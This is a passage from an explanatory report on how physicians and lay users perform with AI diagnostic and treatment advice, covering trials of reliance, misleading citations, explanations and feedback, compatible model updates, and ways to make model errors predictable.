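| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above the group without it |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (clinician first) | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from the paper's counts) |

In all three trials, doctors using a model scored lower than the model alone, although the difference in *From Tool to Teammate* was not statistically significant. The two later trials found much larger gains over unaided doctors than the first. The CORA study had no group that reconsidered without help, so some of its gain may come from looking at the question a second time.

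A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial from April 2026 with GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the researchers' tests at the time. In the trial, 101 generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The score rewarded actions that specialists had rated as appropriate and gave more weight to errors that could cause severe harm.

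Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent GPT-5.4 any messages, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case when they did. Their plans often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their original plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone.

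This looks like under-reliance, but the trial's scoring may exaggerate it. The score rewarded completeness, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down. For example, a busy doctor may not write that a patient should come back if symptoms get worse.

Higher scores on written cases also may not lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had help from a language model and 2.0% of other patients, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Failures were so rare that even a trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

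People without medical training gain even less, because they may not know which symptoms matter or recognise the right answer. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain and three older models, including GPT-4o. The models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people who used them identified it in less than 34.5%. One of the researchers explains in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but users did not always notice or remember it.

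### Rejected advice and misleading citations

In the CORA study, only CORA was right at first in 171 of 736 answers, and only the physician was right in 48. Choosing correctly between the two every time would have given a score of 94%. The physicians could partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to beat CORA alone. To do that, they had to keep their own answer about 3.6 times as often when only they were right as when only CORA was. They kept it 65% of the time when only they were right and 36% when only CORA was, which is 1.8 times as often.

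Chanda and colleagues consider it more dangerous for an expert to give up a correct answer than to keep a wrong one. In their study, however, experts missed 61 correct answers by relying too little on the model and lost 17 by relying on it too much.

Physicians trusted CORA more when its citations seemed to support its answer, whether or not the answer was right. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought one did. A cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct.

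These last numbers are small, and the study did not vary the citations experimentally. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to see support for the alternative.

### What explanations and stated confidence have changed

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference to how well the pairs did, although many designers had expected explanations to help people spot errors. In the 2026 update, pairs improved more on people working alone when the AI explained its answer, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link when pairs are compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations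 did not remove the effect.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for these disappointing results. It re-examines the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and finds that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, people cannot learn which explanations go with wrong answers. Pairs did worse than the better of the person or the model alone when people had explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31). When people had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

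The positive estimate is based on only 24 comparisons. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The explanation is plausible but needs a direct test.

Stated confidence has a similar limit. If a model claims to be 95% sure of its right and wrong answers alike, the number doesn't help the doctor separate the 8 cases from the 18. Even an accurate overall figure is not enough, because she can learn from it how often the model is wrong but not in which cases. A registered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gives physicians both the model's overall accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

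### Why a more accurate model can be a worse partner

A user who has learned where a model fails can lose that advantage when the developer updates the model. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make a model more accurate and still lower the performance of the user and model as a team, if the new model makes errors the old one did not.

Suppose a model is right on all 90 adults in a set of 100 cases and wrong on all ten children. The doctor has noticed this, so she follows the model for adults and decides the children's cases herself, getting eight of the ten right. Together they score 98. The developer then releases a version that makes only six errors, all on adults and with no obvious pattern. If she carries on as before, the team gets 84 adults and eight children right, for a score of 92. If she learns that the new version is reliable for children and follows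 it every time, the score is 94, still lower than before the update.

Bansal and colleagues proposed to penalise new errors during training. In simplified form, the new model minimises

ordinary error + λ × error on the cases that the old model got right.

A larger λ means the developer is willing to give up more accuracy to avoid surprising existing users. One measure of compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example, this is 84 of 90, or 93%.

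It is unclear how widely developers measure this for today's language models, which they replace every few months. None of the physician trials above followed the same doctors through an update. Comparing the two versions' accuracy is not enough, since the rise from 90% to 94% in the example would look like plain progress. A hospital could run both versions on past cases and list those that only the old one got right. It could also postpone the update if it controls the model. Chanda and colleagues chose a model with openly available weights partly because clinics cannot prevent version changes in a model they can reach only through a provider's online interface.

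### People do not choose partners by score alone

Users also decide which system to work with, and the score only partly explains their choice. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play a game called Coins with trained agents. Two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. In the standard version, players earn 1 point for each coin they take, but when they take a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Some agents had learned to value both players' rewards and others only their own. The researchers also made half of the agents clumsy by replacing about half of their moves.

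After playing, people rated how warm and well-intentioned the agent seemed, and how competent and intelligent. In the third of three studies, 301 people played a round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions predicted this choice better than their score did, and still helped predict it after the researchers accounted for the score.

Warmth accounted for most of this. People preferred agents that seemed warmer in all three studies. In the first two, they were less likely to choose an agent that seemed more competent, possibly because a skilful selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins. Perceived competence made no difference in the third. A medical model does not compete with the doctor, so doctors may well prefer a more competent one. But players in Overcooked, who share every point, also rated a considerate agent above one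 that scored higher. If doctors choose models in the same way, they may prefer one with a pleasant manner over one whose errors they could catch.

### Train the users or make the errors predictable

One position is that users should learn when a system is reliable. Berger and colleagues call for more research on how users learn this, including experiments that vary the feedback people receive. In three studies with detailed data, participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals. Experience also seems to change how people supervise coding agents, since experienced users interrupt them more often than new users do.

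General courses about AI are a weaker remedy, because knowing that models make mistakes does not tell a doctor which answer is wrong. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to some of them, and these physicians scored significantly lower than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not make the physicians immune to bad advice.

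Feedback on individual cases could teach her that, but only if it arrives soon enough and the errors follow a pattern. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and by then the hospital may be using another model. Current models also make some errors that no reasonable amount of practice would teach a user to expect. When Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the advice, every model they tested did worse. In the British experiment, one user described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent the user to hospital. Another described the same symptoms with a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room.

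The other position is therefore to change the system, or how people use it, so that users can predict where it will fail. Bansal's penalty keeps errors where users already expect them. Another option is to divide the work in advance, so that nobody has to decide whom to trust in each case. In *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans* (Bittel, 2026), the machine-learning researcher Aarti Singh suggests using AI in cancer screening to flag scans that the radiologist may have missed, because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. The radiologist then needs to recheck only those scans. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs that divided the work did better relative both to people alone and to the better of the person or the AI alone, although the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

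A developer who keeps a model's errors in a familiar pattern may have to give up some accuracy. Predictable errors are most useful when the person can do something about them, like the doctor who took over the children's cases. If she were no better than the model on those cases, knowing about the errors would only tell her when to ask a colleague.

The two remedies also depend on each other. A doctor can learn a model's weaknesses only if they are regular and last long enough for her to notice them, and that regularity helps her only once she knows about the weaknesses. If a model changes every few months, it makes sense to work on the model first, because otherwise each update can make what its users have learned out of date.
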